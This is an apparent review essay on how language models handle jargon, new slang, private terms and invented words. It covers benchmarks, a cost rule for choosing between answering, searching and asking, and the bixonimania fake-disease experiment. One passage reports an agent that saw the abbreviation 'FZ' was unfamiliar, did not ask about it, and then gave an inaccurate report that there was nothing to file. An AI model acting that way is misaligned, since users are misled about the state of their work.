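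"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) gives a reason why errors arise before a model is tested. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and his coauthors expect a model trained only to predict that text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

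The meaning of a term such as "bikeshedding" is partly arbitrary, like a person's birthday, because nothing about bicycles or sheds explains why programmers use it for arguments over trivia. But even one sentence that uses a term may contain clues to its meaning, while a sentence that mentions a person rarely contains clues to their birthday. The 20% figure therefore doesn't apply to jargon, though the general point about rare, arbitrary facts does.

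The argument about incentives convincingly explains why models guess at all, but it explains less about the differences between them. The makers of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 faced much the same tests, yet one model gave invented answers on PhantomBench ten times as often as the other. Developers can evidently teach models to abstain despite the incentives. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google trained Gemma 2 on examples that encouraged it to decline to answer, and that the makers of Llama 3.1 documented similar training.

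### Terms that are real but unrecorded

A term can exist without appearing in a corpus. Dolma's documents go up to 2023, so "vibe coding" would probably have passed Jung and Gonen's filter as a made-up term. To see how much such cases mattered, they had a model with Google Search look up 2,260 of their concepts. It flagged 104 as existing, and removing those didn't change the findings.

Some of the made-up terms have an obvious meaning even though nobody uses them. Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor would naturally take "levamisole dermatitis" to mean skin inflammation caused by the drug. A model that gives this meaning without hedging counts as hallucinating. That seems harsh, because this reading follows from the ordinary way of combining medical words and needs no special convention. The error is more serious for the made-up legal term "contempt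 bonis", because its parts don't settle what it would mean.

Private terms are a harder case, because a search can't find them either. Suppose five colleagues use "goose ticket" to mean a customer complaint that returns every spring. The phrase may never appear in a public document, but a new colleague who applied it to every complaint would be using it wrongly. If the new colleague asked a chatbot what it means, "There is no such term" would be false, while "I don't know this term, but your team may use it" would be true and helpful. PhantomBench would count both answers as abstentions, so a good score doesn't show that a model can distinguish a term it doesn't know from one that doesn't exist. The signals Ferrando and colleagues found indicate only whether a model can recall facts about a name, so they could give it grounds for saying that it doesn't know "goose ticket", but not for saying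 that nobody uses it.

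## Familiar words with specialist or recent meanings

A specialist use of a familiar word is harder to notice than an unfamiliar phrase such as "goose ticket". A language model has seen "dressings" many times, in recipes as well as in hospital records, so any internal signal for unknown terms would probably stay inactive when the word appears in a surgeon's note, and the model may apply the wrong meaning. Only the surrounding text can show which sense the writer intended, as with a statistician's use of "bias".

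### Dressings and compression

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested how models handle medical terms in sentences from patients' records. In the definition test, the model chooses a term's meaning from five definitions, four of which are wrong but similar to the right one. In the jargon test, the model decides whether a term is specialised vocabulary that a layperson would probably not understand. Half of the terms fit that description.

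They gave both tests to the general-purpose model Llama 3.1 and to UltraMedical, a version of Llama 3.1 trained further on medical text. Both models have 8 billion parameters.

| | Definition test | Jargon test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 58.8% |
| UltraMedical 8B | 74.1% | 53.1% |

The medical training did not help. The difference on the definition test could be due to chance, but the one on the jargon test is too large for that.

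The two models also made opposite mistakes on the 565 jargon-test questions that only one of them answered correctly. The general model was wrong on 197 of these, and in 196 cases it had missed a piece of jargon, such as "dressings" in the sense of wound coverings or "compression" as the name of a treatment for diseased veins. UltraMedical was wrong on the other 368, and 367 of those were false alarms. It classed "elevated", "consumption" and "vaccination" as jargon, apparently because they appeared in clinical notes. Across the whole test, the general model's errors were roughly balanced between missed jargon and false alarms, so it tended to overlook jargon only by comparison with UltraMedical.

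UltraMedical was also overconfident. If a model gives each answer in a set 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be right. UltraMedical's answers were right less often than its confidence implied, particularly when its confidence was high, which is when a doctor or patient would be least likely to check them.

Keng and Sun suggest that the general model interpreted "dressings" in its culinary sense. The jargon test can't confirm this, because the model only answered yes or no. It may have interpreted the word as bandages and classified it as familiar to most patients, which seems reasonable. Some of UltraMedical's false alarms are also debatable. The terms that counted as ordinary came from a list that medical experts had marked as hard for people with a seventh-grade education, but Keng and Sun reclassified them because their medical definitions were close to ordinary dictionary ones.

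The definition test is better evidence about meaning, but its instructions identify the term as medical jargon. A chatbot that summarises a surgeon's note has to recognise the jargon without that label. Neither test therefore measures how often a model gives an unlabelled clinical word its everyday meaning.

The study also examined the two models' internals and found that both relied on largely the same components. Medical training seems mainly to have strengthened a few that favour the answer "jargon". Reducing the influence of those components raised UltraMedical's score on the jargon test from 53.1% to 56.1%, correcting 270 false alarms but causing 146 new misses. One of the components behind the false alarms was also among the most useful for choosing definitions, so a developer could not simply remove it. This fits the mixed results of specialist training on made-up terms, since a model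 can learn that clinical notes are full of jargon without getting better at telling which words are jargon.

These are small models, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so the scores say little about what today's best models can do.

### Fish farming

Some evidence about larger models comes from Chinese internet language, where everyday words often acquire new senses. The Chinese for "fish farming", for example, now also means keeping several romantic prospects at once. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,759 new expressions, of which 850 are old words with new senses. It asks models to define each word on its own and, separately, to pick which of four sentences containing the word uses the new sense.

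| Model | Defines the new sense | Picks the sentence that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54.9% | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.7% | 95.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 67.1% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.1% | 86.8% |

Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that current models handle different senses well in context seems too generous. Three of the four sentences in their test use the standard meaning, so a model can find the one that uses the new sense by looking for the odd one out, without knowing what the new sense is. This would explain how Qwen3 4B, a small model that could define barely a quarter of the new senses, still picked the right sentence 87% of the time.

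The question also reveals that one of the sentences uses a new sense, a cue that ordinary messages lack. "He's been fish farming since the break-up" is odd enough to make a reader look for another meaning, but "He spends his weekends fish farming" makes sense either way. A model that has learned both senses could still summarise the second message wrongly.

Other benchmarks of new vocabulary mostly leave out familiar words that have gained new meanings. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) and *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) both include only new Korean forms, because it is hard to establish when an old word first acquired a new sense. The reason is sensible, but the restriction leaves less evidence about the words that are hardest to notice.

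Kim and colleagues asked models how a word was formed, for instance by joining two words or by abbreviating a phrase, then supplied the correct definition and asked again. Among 13 commercial models, the definition raised average accuracy by 10.8 percentage points for words newer than a model's training data but by only 3.3 points for older ones. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that a model's existing analysis of a word is hard to correct. If so, correcting a chatbot about a familiar word may have less effect than explaining a new one. The evidence is indirect, though, since a model could accept the definition and still be wrong about how the word was formed.

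### Words newer than the training data

A model's *cutoff* is the date at which its training text ends. Researchers at first collected recent words and checked whether models knew them. NewTerm, a benchmark from 2024, added 300 new dictionary terms a year. Kim and colleagues instead dated 4,271 Korean words and compared each date with the cutoffs of 21 models. GPT-5.6 sol, one of the strongest, defined 57.5% of the words from before its cutoff and 19.5% of those from after.

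Three models also received some help with words from after their training cutoffs. The table shows how often they then gave a fully correct definition.

| Model | Word alone | With one sentence that uses it | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15% | 17% | 52% |

Each row covers only about 50 words, so small differences mean little, but search clearly helps. Still, it wasn't always better than an example sentence. Forty-six of the words were too new for all three models, and even with search, no model could fully define nine of these. For two of those nine, a single example sentence had been enough for at least one model.

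The low scores for the word alone don't show how often the models made up a meaning, because the graders counted "I don't know" as wrong.

Language models can struggle even with words that appeared shortly before their training cutoff. The five models that Kim and colleagues followed over time could define only 13% to 30% of the words from their own cutoff year. People keep writing about a new word for years after it appears, so a model trained soon after its first use has seen little of that text. Lee and colleagues found the same decline for more recent words in a collection from Korean newspapers, but giving the model an example sentence reduced it. GPT-5.4's definitions scored an average of 7.5 out of 10 without an example and 8.7 with one.

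Fill-in-the-blank tests can overstate what models know. In Kim and colleagues' test, models chose the right word about 86% of the time even when they couldn't define it. Lee and colleagues used wrong options that were closer in meaning or form to the right one, and GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 66% of the time. Most mistakes were choices of those close alternatives. So a model can often tell roughly what sort of word a sentence needs without knowing how one new word differs from another.

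### What an example can teach

If errors with new words come mainly from missing data, a few good examples should correct them. Zhao and colleagues tested this with the 1,058 expressions that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to define. One example sentence corrected 37% to 50% of the failures, depending on the model, and three corrected 53% to 67%, which suggests that missing data explains many of the errors. Another sign is that Kimi-K2.5, from a Chinese company, did far better than GPT-5.1 on abbreviations of Chinese phrases in Latin letters (77% against 47%), presumably because its training data contained more of them.

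However, another model had written the example sentences using the definitions, so they were probably more revealing than most real posts, which vary a great deal. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected about 30 social media posts for each of 1,127 Chinese buzzwords. One of these, literally "gutlessness fee", is a complaint about pay that doesn't make up for what people put up with. A post that only asks "What is the gutlessness fee?" reveals nothing about its meaning.

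Picking out the useful posts was also hard, because it is difficult to recognise a sentence that reveals a word's meaning without already knowing that meaning. With GPT-4o mini, definitions based on ten random posts per word scored 2.64 out of 5 for accuracy. Definitions based on ten posts chosen by standard rules for dictionary examples scored 2.21, and those based on posts chosen by a system trained to select informative ones scored only 2.66.

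Huang and colleagues found that even with the posts, models did much worse on words they hadn't already known. GPT-4o's best score was 3.75 for words it knew and 2.71 for the rest. The researchers attribute this gap to weak inference from context. But they counted a word as known if the model could define it without any posts, so words with an obvious meaning would tend to be counted as known and words with misleading parts as unknown. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how misleading the words are.

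### Surface readings and near misses

Wrong definitions can also come from a surface reading or an older sense of a word. Kim and colleagues give an example of each. Models read the Korean abbreviation *naesegabul* as the words for "next life" and "advance payment", which it resembles, instead of recovering the phrase it shortens. In the Korean version of "taco trade", a model may take "taco" for the food, but here it is an acronym for "Trump always chickens out", a joke among investors about the US president's tariff threats.

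*CIBuzzBench* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests for such errors separately. For each of 3,001 Chinese buzzwords, a model chooses the best English equivalent from four options. One wrong option is a literal translation, one is on a related topic but has the wrong meaning, and one is a near miss, which is used similarly in conversation but means something slightly different. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between about 79 and 88 out of 100. Most of their mistakes were literal translations or near misses. When the instructions were in Chinese instead of English, the share of literal translations among the mistakes fell and the share of near misses rose. Chinese instructions may have made the models less likely to translate word for word.

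People say "Yue Lao has resigned", referring to the Chinese god of marriage, to mean that money now matters more than love. All six models chose "cupid quit" over "money over love". That choice keeps the image and replaces the god with a Western counterpart, but it omits the point about money, which nobody could infer from the phrase's words alone.

A model can also explain an expression correctly and then revert to its literal meaning, particularly when the expression looks as ordinary as a number. Chinese internet users write "4000+" as a coded curse that wishes death on someone's whole family. GPT-5.5 explained this correctly when asked what the expression meant. But when asked to choose an English equivalent, it picked "four thousand plus", and it also classed the expression as harmless.

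### Jokes about a shared event

Some Chinese internet users call crisp food "treetree". *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to a streamer who ate on camera and pronounced the Chinese for "crunchy" so that it sounded like "tree tree". Viewers repeated it in the comments, and it spread. "Crunchy" is a correct paraphrase, but a person has to know about the streamer to understand why anyone finds the word funny.

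Unlike a technical term, an in-joke of this kind gets much of its point from an event that the group remembers. Xie and colleagues asked models for the meaning and the origin of popular Chinese phrases. Human raters accepted 73.6% of the meanings DeepSeek-V3 gave but only 35.4% of the origins. For GPT-4o, the figures were 53.9% and 18.5%. These models are now old, and the raters agreed with one another only moderately, but the gap was large for every model.

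Zhao and colleagues found a related gap in newer models. Many Chinese jokes replace a phrase with characters that sound similar. Kimi-K2.5 could describe one such joke as a homophone of a phrase meaning "lose one's wits", but wrote a word for dementia when asked to restore the phrase. It failed to restore 27.9% of the sound-alike expressions it had described correctly. When models failed, they mostly wrote something with the same meaning instead of the original words, which loses the pun.

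A definition that leaves out a term's origin can also lead to misuse. Suppose the five colleagues began to say "goose ticket" after their manager announced that a complaint about geese in the car park was settled for good, and the complaint came back the next spring. The phrase now means any complaint that returns every spring, but the colleagues also use it to tease the manager. A chatbot given only the definition could sort complaints correctly and then put "goose ticket" in a report to the manager, which would embarrass the colleagues.

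The benchmarks can't show how well models handle jokes this private, because researchers filter them out. Xie and colleagues kept only phrases that at least one of five annotators recognised, and Zhao and colleagues required at least five posts on a major social network. Lee and colleagues excluded expressions specific to one group, and Kim and colleagues excluded jokes by a single speaker. These filters are a reasonable way to get reliable answers, but they mean the scores cover only jokes that had already spread beyond the people who first shared them. Models probably do worse on the rest unless someone explains the story behind the joke.

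### Teaching a model a new word

Developers can also add a word to a model directly. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, a new token with its own vector. To make the word mean "single-sentence", they took 700 questions, used the new word to request that kind of answer in each, and paired each question with a one-sentence answer. They then trained only the new vector to make such answers more likely.

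Without the new word, the model's answers averaged about 43 sentences. Adding the word closed 98% of the gap between that length and the length of the training examples. Across seven meanings, including "flattering" and "wrong", the average was 92%.

The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant, although its training had included no definitions. They tested each description by putting it in the request in place of the word and measuring whether the answers changed in the same way. On average, the descriptions closed 83% of the gap. But for one word, which meant an answer that uses "like" very often, the description closed only 32%, even though the word itself worked fully. The model could use that word without being able to explain it, just as a new programmer may be able to spot bikeshedding but not define it.

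When the researchers asked for synonyms of the "single-sentence" word, one suggestion was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from about 43 sentences to 16, although the suggestion had looked like a mistake. The same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate model that had never had the training. "Lack" therefore has an effect on these models that no human community has given it. Here the human reader has only a surface reading to go on, and can find out what the word does only by trying it.

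These experiments taught a small model styles of answering, not technical concepts, so they don't show that a developer could teach "double crux" in the same way. The method also avoids the main difficulty with familiar words, because the new word had its own vector and only one meaning. "Dressings" is spelled the same in a recipe and a surgeon's note, so even a model that has learned both senses has to choose between them each time.

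## When to answer, search, ask or leave the term as it stands

A chatbot that finds "dressings" in a surgeon's note can explain the word from what it learned in training, search for how surgeons use it, ask the user about it, or copy it into its answer unexplained. These options supply different information, so the best one depends on what the chatbot doesn't know.

### What each option settles

Searching can show how a community uses a term, but not which community a speaker has in mind. If a user asks what "double crux" means, a model can find the definition in CFAR's essay. But someone who writes only "the estimate shows bias" may be a statistician or a lawyer, and looking up each field's definition of "bias" won't show which one they mean. The model can ask, and the speaker can answer in a word.

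When a user doesn't know what a term means, asking where they came across it is often better than asking what they mean by it. A newcomer who saw "double crux" in an invitation can't define it, but will know where they saw it, and the reply also helps the chatbot decide where to search.

A chatbot may not need to know what a term means to summarise or translate a text that uses it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* describes a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in Exhibit A and requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of them. Even if the chatbot never saw Exhibit A, its summary can preserve the contract's meaning by keeping "the Trademarks", with the capital letter. Changing the term to "the company's brands" would make the distributor's duty wider than it is.

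Copying a term works only if readers can tell whose term it is. If a chatbot copies "bias" from a statistician's report into a memo for lawyers, they will probably read it in the legal sense. A chatbot that isn't sure what the statistician meant can write "bias (the statistician's term)", which at least tells the lawyers whom to ask. Copying the term doesn't help a user who has asked what it means.

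### A rule with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how to choose. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a wrong explanation costs the user 10 units of trouble, a search costs 0.5 in delay, and a question costs 1.5 because it interrupts the user. The average costs are then:

- answering: 10 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the model's own explanation is right
- searching: 0.5 + 10 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the chance that the search leads to the right meaning
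- asking: 1.5 + 10 × *u*, where *u* is the chance that the user can't say

| Case | Answer | Search | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published jargon the model half knows (*p* = 0.7, *r* = 0.95, *u* = 0.02) | 3 | **1** | 1.7 |
| A team's private joke (*p* = 0.2, *r* = 0.3, *u* = 0.02) | 8 | 7.5 | **1.7** |
| A term the model knows well (*p* = 0.97, *r* = 0.95, *u* = 0.02) | **0.3** | 1 | 1.7 |

If search is 95% reliable, answering from memory has the lowest expected loss only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. That threshold falls when mistakes matter less. If an error counts as a loss of 1 instead of 10, answering at *p* = 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.3, compared with 0.55 for searching, so a chatbot can reasonably guess at a slang word in a song lyric. If there is a 90% chance that the newcomer with the invitation can't say what "double crux" means, asking them has an expected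 loss of 10.5, which is worse than the loss of 10 from a certain error.

Leaving a term unexplained also makes work for a reader who doesn't know it and has to find out what it means. Suppose we score that work as 2. If a summary goes from one surgeon to another, who has a 5% chance of not knowing an abbreviation, the expected work from leaving it unexplained is 0.1. If the summary goes to a patient, who has an 80% chance of not knowing it, the expected work is 1.6, and the chatbot would do better to look the abbreviation up and explain it.

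In the table, every failed search is assumed to end in a wrong explanation, but a model that recognises the failure can ask instead. For the private joke, searching first and asking only if the search fails has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.7 × 1.7 = 1.69, almost the same as asking at once. For the published jargon, the expected loss is about 0.59. Under these assumptions, a model that recognises failed searches loses almost nothing by searching first. A failed search does more harm when it returns something that looks like an answer, because the model may then explain the term wrongly instead of asking.

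The comparison follows a standard principle of decision theory. *CATWAY* (2026), a paper on when robots should ask about their instructions, states that asking is worthwhile only if the reply lowers the expected cost of the decision by more than the cost of the question. For the published jargon, the reply lowers the expected cost from 3 to 0.2, and this reduction of 2.8 exceeds the question's cost of 1.5.

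Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to ask. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask for clarification when their best available action could turn out much worse than the one they would choose with full information. An employee whose manager says "Let's stop bikeshedding" may not know exactly what the word means, but doesn't need to ask if the right response to every plausible meaning is to get back to the agenda.

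Whether to ask also depends on how many agents need the same person's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) that work on different jobs but share one human supervisor. If one agent searches instead of asking, the supervisor has more time to help the others. But each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, and an agent can do other work while it waits for a reply. A chatbot with one user at the keyboard should therefore ask more readily than one of twenty agents that report to the same engineer.

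### When the model is too sure

The rule depends on the real chance that the model is right, but the model has only its own estimate. Suppose it is right about a piece of jargon 70% of the time but estimates 97%. It will calculate an expected loss of 0.3 from answering, compared with 1 from searching, and so it will answer. The true expected loss from answering is 3, so it should have searched. A model that underestimates its accuracy will sometimes search when it should have answered, but this mistake is less serious because it wastes only a little time.

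*When Local Definitions Are Missing* shows how badly such estimates can fail. It uses invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, with multiple-choice questions that depend on the definitions. Without the definitions, GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words in their usual sense. With the invented costs above, a model with these error rates should search for the first two kinds and answer the third from memory, but it could do so only if it noticed which common words had a new meaning.

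DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model the experiment examined most closely, gave almost no sign of noticing when it was wrong. In pairs of one wrong and one right answer about redefined words, it stated lower confidence in the wrong answer only about 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Asking it again helped little. Across all the questions, it repeated 93 of its 229 initial errors in all ten further answers.

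Having the model define the word first didn't help much either. When it wrote its own definitions from memory, its accuracy rose only from 70% to 71%, because the definitions corrected 86 answers and spoiled 79. Giving it the source's definition raised accuracy to 97%. So if a model doesn't have the local meaning, thinking more about the word is a poor substitute for finding the definition.

These questions were deliberately sensitive to definitions, so ordinary requests would produce fewer errors. The results still suggest that a chatbot shouldn't rely on its own doubts to decide when to search. It could instead look for signs in the text, such as a capitalised noun in a contract, an abbreviation in a company email, or a forum that has its own glossary. Confidence may be more useful after the search. The reported confidence of Jev, another model in the study, separated right answers from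 wrong ones much better once it had a definition.

### How often models ask

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask for information they can't find. They removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Some of these details were definitions. For example, one task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database without saying how short a quick stop is. The agents could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a detail only when asked about it.

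The table gives the results for the database tasks. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with all details supplied | Passed when it had to ask | Missing details it obtained | Questions about a missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
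| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

No model passed more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask for missing details. The pass rates understate how well the models asked, because a model had to obtain every missing detail to pass. One that obtained four out of five failed just like one that obtained none. But the two GPT models did do poorly on the database tasks, where they obtained fewer than a quarter of the details.

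The experiment also supports searching before asking. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. The description alone doesn't show whether the company's files define "quick".

Newer models still rarely ask clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often left requirements unstated, particularly when they wanted information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11.8% of the time. No other model asked one more than 5% of the time.

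Across all models, only 24% of 609 questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said. Asking didn't reliably improve results. On the same tasks, four models did better in the runs where they asked something and five did worse. Part of the reason may be that 9% of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task, and the agents did much worse after those. Real users also give wrong answers about jargon, so the chance that a user "can't say" should include the chance that they say something false.

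Asking too many questions also makes an agent useless. Trinh and colleagues describe an agent that obtains 80% of the missing details in a task by asking fifty questions, which they say would be slower than doing the work by hand. Their main score therefore combines the share of missing details an agent obtains with the share of its questions that are useful. This agent would score only 14.5%.

Models seem to have more trouble deciding to ask than wording the question. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, found that the agents' questions were almost always clear and answerable, but that the agents often failed to recognize when they needed to ask. *ClarEval* (2026) found a similar problem in programming agents given instructions with ambiguous terms. In single exchanges, the agents most often failed by assuming the most likely meaning without saying so. For example,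 an agent told to "clean up" a table of data would delete every row with a missing value. Other agents asked only "Can you provide more details?", which doesn't tell the user which term was unclear.

A model can identify a term as unfamiliar and still do nothing to find out what it means. *X-SYNTH* (2026) describes a seller who received an email with the subject "Create FZ for PO". In its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that both abbreviations were unfamiliar and listed a document, a system and a process step as possible meanings of FZ. It then reported that there were no new business opportunities to file. At that company, FZ stood for "Formal Zone", the place where sellers file new business opportunities. Asking the seller would have settled the meaning, though a public search would not have helped. The company's own records also contained enough evidence, since a second system worked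 out the meaning from 47 of the seller's earlier interactions.

Developers can train models to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking useful questions, and it then asked better ones and passed more tasks, including tasks of a kind it hadn't trained on. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) used one reward for asking at the right time and another for asking something informative. Without the timing reward, the model asked less often, and about twice as many of its questions failed. In some of these failures, the model answered its own question before the user could reply.

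### A company dictionary

Some developers have made the search automatic, so that it runs whether or not the model is uncertain about a term. An, Ding and colleagues (2024) built an early example, *Golden-Retriever*, for engineers at Western Digital, a maker of data storage. New engineers there had to search a large collection of internal documents full of abbreviations. Ordinary systems of the time retrieved passages that resembled the user's question and gave them to a language model. When someone asked about the "PUC architecture" of a memory chip, such a system expanded PUC as "Process-Unit-Controller" instead of the correct "Peripheral Under Cell".

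Golden-Retriever interprets the jargon before it retrieves any documents:

1. A language model lists every piece of jargon and every abbreviation in the question.
2. The model picks the context of the question from a fixed list, since "RAG" means one thing in computing and another in genetics.
3. Ordinary software, not the model, looks up the listed terms in the company's dictionary.
4. The system adds the context and the definitions to the question, and only then searches the documents.
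5. If the dictionary lacks a term, the system says so and tells the user to check the spelling or ask the manager of the dictionary to add it.

The order matters because a search based on the wrong meaning of PUC returns the wrong documents, and no later step can fully repair that. On 58 quiz questions from the company's training material, Llama 3 averaged 21.2 correct answers by itself, 27 with ordinary retrieval and 38 with Golden-Retriever, which still got about a third of the questions wrong.

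The last step avoids the worst outcome in the invented example because the system reports a failed lookup instead of guessing. But the system looks up only the terms the model lists in the first step. An and colleagues tested that step with random abbreviations, and Llama 3 missed 30% of them when a question contained only one. They didn't test familiar words with a special meaning, which are harder to spot than a string of capitals. A company could reduce this problem by having the software check every word in the question against the dictionary, though this would also return some irrelevant definitions.

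### When a search finds the wrong thing

Few terms are defined in a company dictionary, and the 95% reliability in the invented example is too high for some kinds of search. In the contract experiments of *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, a system that retrieved passages resembling each question found the definition the question depended on only 29% to 44% of the time. A clause about reporting misuse of the Trademarks doesn't resemble the clause that defines them, so a system should search for the definition separately. Even when the models saw the contract's definition, it corrected only about half of their errors.

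Searching can also make a model less likely to say that a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved models' accuracy on answerable questions but made them worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. The problem was greatest in reasoning models, in long conversations and when the search returned irrelevant pages. Models abstained much more often if the results included a page stating that the thing asked about didn't exist or that the question had no answer.

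People rarely publish pages pointing out that an invented term isn't real. Nobody had written that "you can't lick a badger twice" isn't a saying until Google's system explained it as if it were one. A search for an invented term therefore returns either nothing or pages about something similar, and a model that treats those pages as evidence will explain the term as if it were real. The problem is worse if someone has deliberately published pages containing the term.

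### Bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye disease that supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show her students how information travels from the web into a language model. The name itself was a clue that the disease was fake, because doctors use "-mania" for psychiatric conditions.

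Her team published two blog posts and then two preprints, which are research papers that no journal has reviewed. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 26 April. It gave the disease a frequency of 1 in 90,000 people and described a program that could detect it with 92% accuracy, but it also included the words "this entire paper is made up". In it, the team thanked a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise, the spaceship in *Star Trek*. One of its references ended with the words "Fictional Reference".

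The second preprint, *Bixonimania*, appeared on 6 May 2024. It reported a trial in which "fifty made-up individuals" sat under a blue lamp for up to twelve hours a day. The Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, funded it "for its work in advanced trickery". The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means roughly "lying loser", and neither his university nor its city exists.

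Some clues took a little knowledge to spot. The trial found the strongest effect in people with "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z", but dermatologists number the Fitzpatrick types from I to VI. Both preprints gave blue light a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red. Both also cited papers about bixonimania from 2022 or 2023, before anyone had invented the word.

Chatbots presented bixonimania as a real disease, although scientists had invented it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarises Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 account in Nature. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted it. Some of these answers were to questions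 that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids.

In the second kind of conversation, as Osmanovic Thunström describes it, a chatbot told about pink eyelids first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after the user had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. This is less alarming than the headlines, but a patient who has ruled out the common explanations may be especially ready to accept a rare one.

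She attributes the result mainly to how developers collect training text from the web. The dates suggest that live search also played a part, because the chatbots were describing the disease within weeks of the first blog posts, and new text usually takes much longer to reach a model through training. Any answers from before 26 April can't have drawn on the preprints. If live search did play a part, then searching, which was the best option for published jargon in the invented example, led to the error about bixonimania.

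People made the same mistake. In November 2024 the medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. One sentence, citing one of the fake preprints, described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, with research on its mechanism under way. Nothing in the study supported this. The researchers recorded the skin around every patient's eyes as a shade of brown, black or bluish grey, and no patient had the pink eyelids that defined bixonimania.

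Osmanovic Thunström thinks this sentence made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. The journal's editor withdrew the article on 30 March 2026 because of three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease". The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), records that the authors disagreed. On 10 April, the preprint server took down the second preprint, which had been online for almost two years. Its notice, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), called the preprint's content fabricated.

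### Invented terms in patients' notes

In the bixonimania experiment, the false evidence was on the web, but it can also come from the user. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short descriptions of patients, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They gave these to six language models and counted an error whenever a model elaborated on the invention. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives examples, including a blood test for "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". One model described the non-existent Helkand Disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea.

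When the instructions contained no warning about false information, the error rate ranged from 50% to 82%. Most of the rates for questions about made-up terms in PhantomBench were lower, although the models and scoring differed. One possible reason is that the made-up test is mentioned in passing in a patient's history, as a real one would be, and the model is asked to say something useful about the patient rather than the test.

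Omar and colleagues then added a warning that some of the information might be inaccurate. The average error rate fell from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, fell from 53% to 23%. *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, quotes one of them as saying that the warning cut errors "nearly in half". This overstates the average drop, which was a third. Setting the models to always give their most probable answer made no significant difference, which fits the finding that DeepSeek's errors persisted under repeated questioning.

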